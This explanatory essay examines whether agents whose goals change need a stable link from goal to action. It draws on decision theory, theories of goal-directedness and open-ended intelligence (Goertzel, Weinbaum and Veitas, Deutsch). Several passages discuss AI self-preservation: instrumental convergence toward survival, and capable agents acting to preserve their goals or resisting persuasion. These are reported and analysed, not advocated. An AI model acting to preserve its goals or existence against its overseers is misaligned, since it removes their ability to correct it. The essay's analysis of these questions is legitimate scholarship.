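# Changing Goals and Coherent Action: Whether Open-Ended Agents Need a Stable Link from Goal to Action

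## The question and the terms it needs

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that acts for a purpose, including people, animals, companies and some computer programs. A goal is a result that an agent's workings steer its actions toward, whether the agent represents that result to itself or just has it built in. People's goals change over a lifetime, and some theorists of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can) expect the same of every general intelligence. They see such a mind as an open-ended agent, one that keeps producing new problems, goals and abilities that its earlier state did not specify, so they think it is a mistake to model it as pursuing one fixed goal.

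Other theorists reply that even when an agent's goals change, it acts coherently only if its current goal reliably causes its actions and those actions reliably cause the result it intended. "Coherently" means that the agent's choices fit together and do not undermine one another, judged by the agent's own standards. The dispute is about whether open-ended agents need this stable link from goal to action. Much of it depends on the meaning of "stable", which can mean at least three different things.

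### Three senses of "stable"

Suppose a chemist spends five weeks measuring how fast a reaction runs at six temperatures, then publishes the results. A month later she loses interest in chemistry, resigns and takes up the cello. She lacks goal stability because her goal changed over time, but her conduct was not erratic. She showed commitment by keeping her first goal long enough to complete the project it started. At every stage, her goal also determined what she did. She heated water baths to measure reaction rates, and later practised scales to learn to play well.

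That last dependence is the goal-to-action link. An agent's current goal, together with its beliefs about the results of its actions, determines what the agent does, so a different goal would have led to different action. Link stability means that this link keeps working when the goal changes, as the chemist's did.

Now suppose she changes her goal every hour. At nine she wants the reaction rates and switches on the water bath. At ten she wants to play the cello and goes home for the instrument, leaving the bath on. At eleven she wants to learn Portuguese. Her link from goal to action is intact, since each hour her actions follow from that hour's goal. But she has no commitment, so she will never get past the first temperature. How much commitment an agent needs depends on the project. Someone who switches every hour can still finish a task that takes a few minutes.

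In another case, the chemist has wanted the reaction rates steadily for years, but her intentions don't affect what her hands do. When she decides to heat the bath, her hands fold a newspaper, and they would do the same if she wanted to play the cello. Her goal is stable, but she has no goal-to-action link. A milder fault can occur between action and result. If she can control her hands but someone has mislabelled the thermostat, her goal governs her actions, but they don't bring about what she intended.

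Psychologists make similar distinctions about people. Holton and O'Reilly, who study why people stick to goals or abandon them, distinguish the mechanisms that select a goal from those that implement it and those that revise it. This fits the idea that holding a goal and acting on it are separate, but it does not show that one mechanism can change freely while the others stay the same.

### Goals, means and the fixed-goal picture

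The chemist heats the bath because she wants the reaction rates, so heating the bath is an instrumental goal, one she pursues as a means to another goal. If she wants the rates for their own sake, they are a final goal. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns more. Nobody disputes this, and the disagreement is about final goals.

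This complicates the chemist's case. Perhaps she never cared about chemistry or music for their own sake, but wanted absorbing work or her father's admiration. If so, her final goal stayed the same and she only found a better means to it. An observer might be unable to tell for years whether her final goal had changed or only her means. Someone determined to find a fixed final goal behind every change of heart can usually name a vaguer one, but vaguer goals are less useful for predicting what a person will do. For example, we couldn't predict from her desire for absorbing work whether she would choose chemistry or music.

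Decision theorists usually write a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. The agent's beliefs enter as probabilities. For an action *a*, the expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is that outcome's utility. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

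Suppose the chemist has one free evening. If she spends it in the laboratory, she has an 80 per cent chance of finishing her data. If she spends it practising the cello, she has a 60 per cent chance of mastering a piece. An evening that achieves neither has a utility of 0. At first she cares more about chemistry, so she gives finished data a utility of 10 and a mastered piece a utility of 2. The laboratory has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the cello 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so she goes to the laboratory. When she comes to care more about the cello, the two utilities swap. The laboratory now has an expected utility of 1.6 and the cello 6, so she stays at home to practise. This is about the simplest example of a goal-to-action link, since her action changes only because her utilities do, while her probabilities and her way of choosing stay the same.

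A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might face, given what it has observed so far. It differs from a utility function, which ranks outcomes. An agent can have a policy without a utility function, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating below 19 degrees. The chemist with the unresponsive hands has both, but her policy ("fold the newspaper") does not depend on her utilities.

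The three senses of "stable" can be defined in terms of *Uₜ*, the agent's utility function at time *t*. Goal stability means that *Uₜ* is the same at all times. Commitment means that *Uₜ* stays the same from the start of a project to its end. Link stability means that the agent's actions at each time depend on its beliefs and on *Uₜ* in a way that serves *Uₜ*, whatever *Uₜ* is. It does not require *Uₜ* to be constant.

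The formula also splits an agent into a goal (the utilities) and a means of achieving it (the probabilities and the rule for choosing). This split is the core of the fixed-goal picture, and it is also common in AI research. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes it as the standard arrangement in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. One component describes the world, and a separate reward function marks what is desirable. The paper explores the alternative that both develop together from the agent's goal. Not every agent can be divided this cleanly. Armstrong notes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that if designers build an AI around a utility function, they can simply substitute another one, but that many possible agents, including neural networks and humans, do not work that way.

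A fixed-goal agent, in the full sense, has this split and also an outermost decision process that always serves one unchanging final goal. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist set out the assumptions behind this idea. The AI has a single final goal, which is a fixed part of its structure that nothing else in the AI will ever modify. An outermost loop aims at the goal and decides which of the AI's abilities to use and when. If the AI plays chess well, the explanation is its chess routine, since a goal like "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't include how to play an opening. But the outer loop controls the chess routine, and nothing the routine learns can alter the goal.

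Nostalgebraist called that outer loop a "wrapper", and in later forum debates an agent with this structure became a "wrapper-mind". The post objects to the goal's permanence. An agent's preferences could be perfectly consistent on Monday and on Friday, yet change in between. Nostalgebraist's main example is humans, who reason and plan across many domains without a fixed goal directing everything they do. Humans show that general ability, up to the human level, can exist without a wrapper, but their example does not settle whether much more capable agents would end up with one, for instance by acting to preserve whatever goals they had at some point.

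### The two positions

The background to this question is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit in principle on what its final goal can be. Even a very intelligent agent could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

This thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it leaves open how long a combination would last. Armstrong defends a narrower version and expressly does not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense". *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* addresses this gap by criticizing how people use the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. The example works as an illustration that intelligence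 does not guarantee human values, but people who use it also tend to assume that such a crude goal would survive open-ended reflection, which needs a separate argument.

The open-ended view starts from an objection to a well-known definition of intelligence by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that giving an agent a goal already gives it a problem, whereas general intelligence "never starts with solving a problem but much earlier", when the problems themselves take shape. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has built on Weinbaum's theory, writes in *Open-Ended Motivations* that an open-ended intelligence maintains itself as an individual and also transforms itself into something beyond what it was, and that its other goals tend to serve one of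 these two. An observer can often work out afterwards which goals the system was pursuing, but cannot generally foresee the goals it will have after such a transformation. Goertzel also rejects the assumption that goal and means are distinct. In a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he called human goals "interwoven with all the rest of our minds" and expected the same of AGIs. Both there and in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he granted that someone might in principle attach a ridiculous goal to an arbitrarily intelligent system, but denied that this possibility matters much in practice.

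Those who insist on a link from goal to action start from effects. Shapira described goal achievement as the ability to navigate to outcomes, where the future comes out as you intended "because you chose actions that got you there". In *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, the AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2023), asks what a mind must have for a goal to count as its own. He coins "telopheme" for the element that specifies a mind's ultimate effects and "telophore" for the smallest set of elements that turns this specification into action and effect. Without a telophore, he writes, the supposed goal is "just an inscription on a box labeled 'utility function'". He suspects that nearly all minds have a telophore even if they lack a telopheme, and he counts present-day humans among those without a telopheme. In later notes, he doubted that the two separate cleanly, because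 people also value certain ways of thinking and of changing their minds, and such values belong to both the telopheme and the telophore.

These positions contradict each other less than their holders' tone suggests. The open-ended theorists deny goal stability, while their more careful opponents assert link stability. The chemist turned cellist is consistent with both claims. The two sides do conflict over whether a goal can be separated from the means of pursuing it. Link stability is easiest to describe when one can imagine replacing the goal and changing nothing else, as in the free evening example. If Goertzel is right that goals are interwoven with the whole mind, a new goal may also bring new beliefs, abilities and ways of choosing. It is then hard to say what has stayed the same, and so what "the same link" would be. Benson-Tilsen's second thoughts point to the same difficulty from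 the other side.

### Why the answer matters

Many arguments about advanced AI concern agents with fixed goals, and the answer to this question determines whether they carry over to agents whose goals change. A good test case is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents would probably pursue them. One of these is survival, because an agent with a goal for the future can do more for that goal if it still exists. This reasoning assumes that the agent will still have the same goal later. A chemist who knows she will give up chemistry for the cello by spring does little for chemistry by living until summer. But money is useful to her under either goal, because it can buy both reagents and cello lessons.

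A commenter on *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* claims that a mind which keeps changing its goals "will still pursue most convergent instrumental goals". The commenter rejects the wrapper as a starting point for understanding intelligence, so the claim does not depend on a fixed goal. It is plausible for all-purpose resources if each goal lasts long enough for gathering them to be useful. The chemist who switches goals every hour has no reason to save money. An argument for convergence under changing goals may therefore still need some commitment to each goal, and it certainly needs a working link from goal to action.

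Nostalgebraist's own reason for asking the question was alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Nostalgebraist argues that agents with the wrapper are bound to be hard to align, while an AGI more like a human might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion. Another commenter agreed about the uncertainty but thought persuasion was less likely to work on an AGI much smarter than the person talking to it. Persuasion also requires more than changeable goals. The chemist who drops her project every hour has changeable goals, but there would be no point in arguing with her. People would need an agent whose goals change in response to reasons and whose actions then follow the new goals.

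## What makes behaviour goal-directed

Almost everyone agrees that a woodpecker hunting for grubs has a goal and a pendulum swinging to rest does not, but philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have argued for more than eighty years about what the difference is. They call behaviour goal-directed if it occurs because of the results it tends to bring about, but they disagree about what "because" means. Some explain it by the pattern of the behaviour, and others by what causes the behaviour. Their choice affects how they classify agents whose goals change. If goal-directedness is steady movement towards one result, then the chemist who took up the cello counts as less goal-directed than the pendulum.

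### Three hard cases

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom. If someone pushes it back up, it rolls down again. It ends up in the same place every time, yet nobody thinks it is trying to get there.

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a robot that rolls forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser at anything that registers as blue. An observer would conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. In a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots the hologram to no effect and leaves the projector alone. It does the same on every visit. With a colour-inverting lens on its camera, it shoots yellow objects instead. Adding a human-level intelligence that understands holograms makes no difference, because the firing program doesn't use it. Alexander concludes that the robot carries out a behaviour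 without minimizing anything. The goal of eliminating blue objects, if anyone had it, belonged to the people who built the robot.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe players. One computes its moves from the rules using minimax, which searches through the possible continuations, assuming the opponent always replies as well as possible. The other looks up the same moves in a table filled in beforehand. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax player computes new moves and still plays perfectly, while the table player keeps making rows of three and loses to any half-competent opponent. Shah argues that when we say a system has a goal, we are predicting what it will do in situations it hasn't met before.

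### Behaviour that homes in on a result

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early attempt to make purpose scientifically respectable, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) explained purpose by negative feedback, in which a system uses the gap between its present state and its goal to correct what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo works this way, since signals from the ship steer it. A clock's movement is orderly but not purposeful, because it has no final condition to reach. The account also explains one way purposeful action fails. A patient with a damaged cerebellum who lifts a glass of water still wants to drink but cannot control the movement, so the hand overshoots, overcorrects and swings more and more widely until the water spills.

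This theory excludes the marble, but for a rather incidental reason. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object supplies the energy for it, and the marble's energy comes from whoever pushed it up the side. The robot is harder to classify. It never checks whether the blue thing has gone, so it resembles their example of a frog that strikes at a fly too quickly for any signal from the fly to alter the strike. They classed such strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but suggested in the same paragraph that all purposeful behaviour needs feedback. The theory can't distinguish between the tic-tac-toe players while the rules stay the same, because it is based only on a system's inputs and outputs.

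Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel later sought a definition that would cover people, organs and machines. Nagel settled on two marks of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence, which Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Plasticity means that a system can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. Persistence means that it compensates for disturbances and so keeps moving towards that end. Nagel's favourite example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. When the level rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

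A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, since it can start anywhere in the bowl and returns to the bottom when disturbed. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau examines a series of revisions to the definition and finds that each still admits systems that aren't aiming at anything. If the definition requires at least two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band satisfies it, because the band's length varies with temperature while gravity stays the same. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet satisfies it. If it requires a complicated causal path, the rubber-band pendulum satisfies it when the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the band's temperature.

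Bedau thinks that a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl isn't goal-directed because its motion has no value. If the marble and bowl were a creature's organ of balance, the motion would serve a goal, even with the same physics. This account fits organs and tools well but people less well, since a man who ruins himself and his neighbours over a feud benefits nobody and is certainly pursuing a goal. It also leaves open whether the goal controls the behaviour, which the open-ended theorists and their opponents dispute.

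The AI researcher Alex Flint accepts a broader class. His definition of an optimising system, as quoted in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), covers any piece of the world that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations", which includes the marble and its bowl. This may be a good definition of optimisation, but Kenton and colleagues object that it does not distinguish the agent from its surroundings. Flint suggested also asking whether a system is redirectable. Kenton and colleagues reply that this doesn't locate the agent either, because interfering with almost any part of a system changes where it ends up.

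These definitions also leave little room for failure. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, consider the idea that a goal is just an attractor, a state into which a system settles from many starting points. Whatever state the system ended in would then have been its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They keep the attractors but add that the agent must start the behaviour in relation to a goal, then adjust to disturbances or switch methods. It must finish by registering success, trying again or giving up in a way that fits its other goals. Someone who wants ginger ale and finds none in the refrigerator tries the pantry, then a shop, then a café. If the café has none either, accepting iced tea is a sensible end to the search.

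Giving up matters for agents with changing goals. Okasha points out that people often pursue something briefly and then turn to something else, so persistence poorly describes much purposeful human behaviour. The chemist stopped measuring reaction rates when she lost interest, but while she was measuring them her behaviour was as goal-directed as anyone's. A definition that requires persistence makes commitment part of having a goal, and so settles by definition a question the two sides dispute. Okasha adds that behaviour alone seldom reveals which goal a system has. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up, in which case there is no end state from which to infer its goal.

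### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires whenever doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance, and he saw no sharp line between having a goal and behaving as if one had it. For the marble, talk of goals adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity and the slope of the bowl. For the robot and the table player, whether it helps depends on the situation. If we assume the robot wants to destroy blue objects, we can predict its behaviour well until the hologram appears.

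MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a system's policy and a utility function that it might be pursuing. An agent with that utility function could be skilful or clumsy, so for every level of success it could reach they construct the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. They then pick the constructed policy that best predicts the real one and calculate how far it improves on blind guessing:

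MEG(*π*) = max E[ Σ ( log *p*(*d* | *x*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *π* is the system's real policy, and the expectation E is over what happens when the system follows it. The maximum is over the constructed policies *p*. The sum runs over the system's decisions. At each one, *d* is the option the system takes, *x* is the information it has and *n* is the number of options.

Suppose a mouse smells cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and walks towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best constructed policy also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average natural logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For a policy that chooses at random, the average is log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the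 maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system always scores 0 for a result it can't influence.

The score is best understood as a measure of how strong the evidence is that an agent is pursuing a goal. MacDermott and colleagues calculated it for simulated agents that had to reach a goal region on a small grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, a perfect agent's score fell even though the agent was no less competent, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying to succeed.

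Anyone applying MEG has to propose which event counts as the decision. A marble released at random from the left or right side of a bowl always rolls towards the bottom, so if the direction it rolls counts as its decision, it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. MacDermott and colleagues warn about a similar problem in choosing which outcomes the goal concerns. Any policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

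The tic-tac-toe players get equal scores under the ordinary rules because their policies are the same. Their scores should differ when the rules are reversed, but the basic version of MEG gives the same score to a system that reliably gets the worst result as to one that reliably gets the best. Against an unchanged opponent, the table player would therefore score as highly on the reversed game as on the original, even though it now loses. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a simple remedy is to make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

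A deeper limitation is that MEG covers only situations in which someone has observed or run the system. The robot scores high on the goal of destroying blue objects in a world without holograms, but low in a building full of them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that deliberately changing a system's circumstances might distinguish its true goals from results that merely accompany them.

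### Behaviour caused by reasons

Causal accounts start instead from the observation that someone can have one reason for doing something but do it for another. The cellist may want both to play well and to annoy a neighbour who once complained about the noise. Either desire would give her a reason to practise scales at ten in the evening. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that the reason she acts on is the one that causes her to practise. In his view, a reason consists of a desire, or something like one, and a belief that the action would help to satisfy it.

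Kenton and colleagues apply a related idea to systems whose desires nobody can inspect. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. In their example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does qualify, since it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

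The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so it should go right. Now suppose the experimenter makes the floor so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75. Setting off to the right now succeeds with probability only 0.3, so the mouse should set off to the left. If it learns this over repeated trials and changes direction, the goal of getting the cheese explains its choice.

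The same method can separate final goals from means. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that whether the mouse gets cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. A similar experiment could in principle settle whether the chemist wanted music for its own sake or only as a way to win her father's admiration.

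A thermostat that turns on the heater when the room is below 19 degrees is a textbook case of negative feedback. If an electrician reverses the heater's wiring so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on at 17 degrees and leaves it on as the room gets colder. A system that adapted would turn the heater on only when the room was too warm. The thermostat doesn't, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The electrician has to rewire the heater rather than the thermostat, because reversing the contacts inside the thermostat would change its policy directly and would not show whether the policy adapts.

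The other cases also match intuition. If someone cuts a hole in the bottom of the bowl, the marble still rolls down and falls through. The robot keeps shooting at holograms that its laser can't destroy. The table player repeats its old moves, and any adaptation would have to come from whoever writes the table. Only the minimax player changes its own policy. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that in reinforcement learning, the training process adapts to the consequences of actions, but the policy it produces generally does not. However, a program whose code never changes can still respond to what it reads, as the minimax player does when it gets new rules.

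MacDermott, who worked on both papers, later criticised this definition with colleagues. To apply it, someone must label certain variables as "mechanisms", the settings that govern how the other variables behave. In the mouse example, the method finds an agent when the model has these labels, but not when the same causal relationships are described without them. The definition also gives only a yes or no answer, whereas MEG measures the degree of goal-directedness. But the definition suits this dispute better than MEG does, because the claim that a goal controls an agent's actions is a claim about what the agent would do if things were different.

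### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself found a gap in the causal account. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands go slack and the man falls. His desire and belief cause the movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he doesn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson accepted that the reason must cause the action in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

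To tell whether the climber's wish guided his action, we have to ask what he would have done in more than one other situation. If he had believed that his companion was safely clipped to the rock, the thought of dropping him would not have come up and his grip would have held. So even the frightened climber's grip depends on what he thinks letting go would achieve. But suppose he believed that he could drop his companion only by pressing a catch, or the rope snagged. A climber acting on his wish would press the catch or free the rope, while the frightened climber's hands would go slack in both cases. When a goal guides an action, changing the circumstances changes the action to whatever the agent now expects to work.

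Ordinary nervousness fails this test, but the test doesn't settle every philosophical puzzle. If a neuroscientist read a climber's wishes and moved the climber's hands to suit them, the movements would vary in all the right ways, but people disagree about whether they would be the climber's own actions.

Okasha describes similar tests that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses on animals. In one, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to stop wanting that food. If it still presses the lever, the pressing is a habit. In the other, the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action to see whether the rat can learn the change. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha thinks requiring the second is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn what causes the reward.

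### The goal-to-action link

Dickinson's tests vary the goal and the consequences of acting, and a definition of the goal-to-action link needs both. Let *Uₜ* again be the agent's utilities at time *t*, and let *Pₜ* be its beliefs about what each action would lead to. Its action is then

*aₜ* = *f*(*Uₜ*, *Pₜ*),

where *f* is whatever process in the agent turns goals and beliefs into action. The link works to the extent that *f* picks actions with high expected utility across a range of possible goals and beliefs. If the goal changes, the action changes to suit the new goal. If the goal stays the same but the agent comes to believe that a different action would serve it better, the agent switches to that action.

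The chemist's goals were linked to her actions when she chose her evening according to her utilities, but not when her hands folded newspaper regardless of what she wanted. The frightened climber's hands respond to his goals and beliefs, but they can only go slack, so they serve his wish in only a few possible cases. Turning a thermostat's dial from 19 to 22 degrees makes it heat the room for longer, so its behaviour follows its goal, but it has only half the link because it has no beliefs about the heater that could change. The minimax player responds to both its goal and its beliefs. Its goal is in effect the win condition in its rules, and its moves stayed good when that condition was reversed.

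The link from goal to action can work even when the agent fails. A salmon swimming to a dried-up stream is still acting in line with its goal and its information. Those who say that coherent action needs a stable link usually also want actions to produce the intended results, which depends on true beliefs and favourable circumstances as well as on *f*. The definition also doesn't require choices made at different times to be consistent with each other, which is the subject of the coherence theorems.

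The accounts differ over whether the agent must represent its goal. Davidson requires a desire and a belief, and Dickinson requires the animal to represent how the outcome depends on what it does. Okasha thinks an inner representation, which need not be conscious, is the best candidate for what goal-directed processes share. Rosenblueth and colleagues require only a signal of the remaining error. Nagel, Flint and Bedau require no representation. Nor do Barandiaran and Rama, who think a goal can be a tendency of the whole system that is not encoded in any one part. Dennett, like MacDermott and colleagues, leaves it to the observer to attribute the goal, while Kenton and colleagues infer it from experiments without looking inside the agent.

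A goal can be linked to action without being conscious or put into words. If the goal is a separate part of the agent, like a thermostat's dial or a game's win condition, someone can test the link by changing only that part. That test is impossible when goals are interwoven with the whole mind, as Goertzel believes human goals are, but one can still change what the agent's actions lead to and see whether the agent adapts.

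## Why some theories of general intelligence let goals change

The link from an agent's goal to its actions can work regardless of where the goal came from. The chemist would heat the same water bath whether she chose her goal after years of thought or got it from a supervisor. Some theorists of general intelligence think this leaves out the most important part, which is that a general intelligence forms its own goals and can replace any of them. Weinbaum and Veitas reach this conclusion by asking where problems come from. The physicist David Deutsch reaches it from a theory of how minds create knowledge, and the AI researcher Pei Wang reaches it from the limits on what any real system can know and remember.

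### The argument from forming problems

Weinbaum and Veitas direct their argument at Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To give an agent a goal is to give it a problem to solve.
2. General intelligence begins before there is a problem to solve, in the process that forms the problem.
3. An agent that can only work towards given goals takes no part in that process.
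4. So its intelligence is only partly general.

Weinbaum and Veitas consider whether the definition could be rescued by giving the agent a "universal goal" that includes every possible goal. They think this is absurd, because any actions that serve some of those goals will defeat others. An agent has to favour some outcomes over others before it can act intelligently, and they want to know how it comes to favour them. They are right about the universal goal, but their opponents don't need one, because a fixed goal can be quite specific and still leave the agent a great deal to work out.

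Goals differ greatly in how much of a problem they define. The goal of winning a particular chess game specifies nearly everything, including the pieces, the legal moves and what counts as success, while the goal of ridding the world of malaria specifies very little. A doctor who adopted the malaria goal in 1850 could not have posed the problem of keeping mosquitoes away from patients, because nobody knew that mosquitoes carried the disease. She would have had to discover most of the problems she needed to solve, even if she never questioned her goal.

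Step 3 is therefore too strong. An agent with a fixed final goal cannot treat whether to keep that goal as an open question, but it can still form any number of other problems. Weinbaum and Veitas could reply that the doctor took no part in forming the goal itself. That is true, but it makes her intelligence only partly general if "general" covers choosing final goals as well as the range of problems she can pose and solve. Legg and Hutter's definition covers only achieving goals, so the two sides are using the word differently.

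The main support for step 2 is evolution. Living things are excellent solutions to problems that nobody set in advance and that we can identify only afterwards, by watching how they live. Weinbaum and Veitas conclude that evolution deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else does. But the agents that evolution produces needn't share its character, just as a pocket calculator can't invent anything even though it is the result of centuries of invention. Even if goals always emerge from a process that had no goal, an agent might emerge with one goal and keep it permanently. To rule this out, Weinbaum and Veitas have to show that the process continues inside the agent after it exists.

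### Individuation and self-transcendence

They call the process individuation, a term from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon for how an individual thing comes into being. Their example is two people arguing. As long as the two disagree and keep talking, their relationship can change. One may suddenly see the other's point, or the quarrel may turn violent. Anything they agree on becomes a shared structure that shapes the next exchange, while the remaining disagreements keep the argument going. Neither could have predicted the result, because it depends on what happens between them.

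More generally, a structure limits what can happen next, and what happens next changes the structure:

S₁ → O₁ → S₂ → O₂ → S₃ → …

Here each S is a structure and each O is an operation that transforms it. Weinbaum and Veitas compare this to a computer program whose current code can rewrite the code it will run later. At first the sequence may be almost random. If some structures and operations start to recur and support one another, they form an individual that lasts for a while.

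Values emerge in the same way. Sellers in a large market may start with different prices for the same good, but the prices converge as buyers and sellers exchange information. Once a value is steady, it can guide behaviour, just as the need to regulate body temperature leads an animal to seek shade. Some theorists of cognition whose views are otherwise close to Weinbaum and Veitas's think that an organism creates its particular values but that preserving its own identity always comes first. Weinbaum and Veitas think that even this value is not there from the start.

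Weinbaum and Veitas also think that most individuals keep changing, which they call having a fluid identity. Suppose a choir replaces one singer and one song every year. Each year's choir is nearly the same as the last, but after forty years it may have no singer or song in common with the original. Similarly, an agent whose goals change gradually is recognisably the same from one month to the next, but may end up with none of its original goals. Human development fits this picture fairly well, but that doesn't show that every capable agent must develop the same way. Weinbaum and Veitas allow that some identities "crystallize" or change very slowly.

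Goertzel's theory in *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond* has two drives, which are the same tendencies to persist and to change. He calls the drive to persist "individuation" and the drive to change "self-transcendence". Weinbaum and Veitas use "individuation" more broadly. Goertzel describes a chain of systems in which S1 creates or becomes S2, with only a crude understanding of what S2 will be like, and S2 then does the same with S3.

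The chemist's early life shows why S1 might be unable to foresee the goals of S3. At ten she decides to study chemistry because she wants to make explosions. Through studying, she comes to understand reaction rates and wants to measure them. She couldn't have had that goal at ten because she didn't know what a reaction rate was. She then chooses a research career without knowing which questions she will care about once she has learned to do research. At each stage, acting on her current goal leads her to new goals that she couldn't have described before.

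Goertzel thinks the two drives both help and hinder each other. A system must be a strong individual to transform itself radically, but the transformation tends to weaken it as an individual, so he expects systems to alternate between stability and upheaval. Some may even lose track of how their earlier and later selves are connected. For example, a mind that thinks quickly but has little memory may forget the steps it went through as it changed and be unable to reconstruct them.

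Goertzel has no objection to calculating expected reward, as long as the reward function isn't fixed. In OpenCog, his AGI design, the system can think about a reward function and revise it. He allows that there may be no top-level motivation to guide these revisions, but he prefers to say that there is one, which he labels G0. It is to maintain individuation and to self-transcend, and he calls it "the core goal that every Open-Ended Intelligence ultimately aspires toward".

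G0 is arguably a fixed final goal, since the system never gives it up and its other goals tend to be means to it. But it is very different from a goal of making paperclips. Half of G0 is to become something the system can't yet comprehend, so the system can't list the possible outcomes and give each one a utility. Goertzel calls G0 self-contradictory and proposes to handle it with paraconsistent logic, in which a statement can be both true and false. Much like the chemist's wish for absorbing work, G0 also gives little indication of what a system will do. So an open-ended agent might keep one very abstract goal forever while changing every goal specific enough to explain a particular action. The dispute over goal stability would then depend partly on how abstract a description of the goal one accepts.

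### Goals as ideas that a mind can criticise

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives a different argument for changeable goals. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations in this way. He argues that no idea can be off limits to a thinking mind, and that objectives are ideas too. A thinker therefore invents, criticises and improves its objectives as it goes along.

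Deutsch contrasts AGI with chess programs. He says every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from narrowing the program's search to lines of play that lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. He adds that nobody could prove from an AGI's initial state, without running it, which thoughts it will never have. If he is right, nobody could prove in advance that it will keep its goal either.

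Deutsch still considers the choice of goals central. He says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", in remarks quoted in The Decoder's article *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He was answering Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had asked about a future model that solves quantum gravity and can explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

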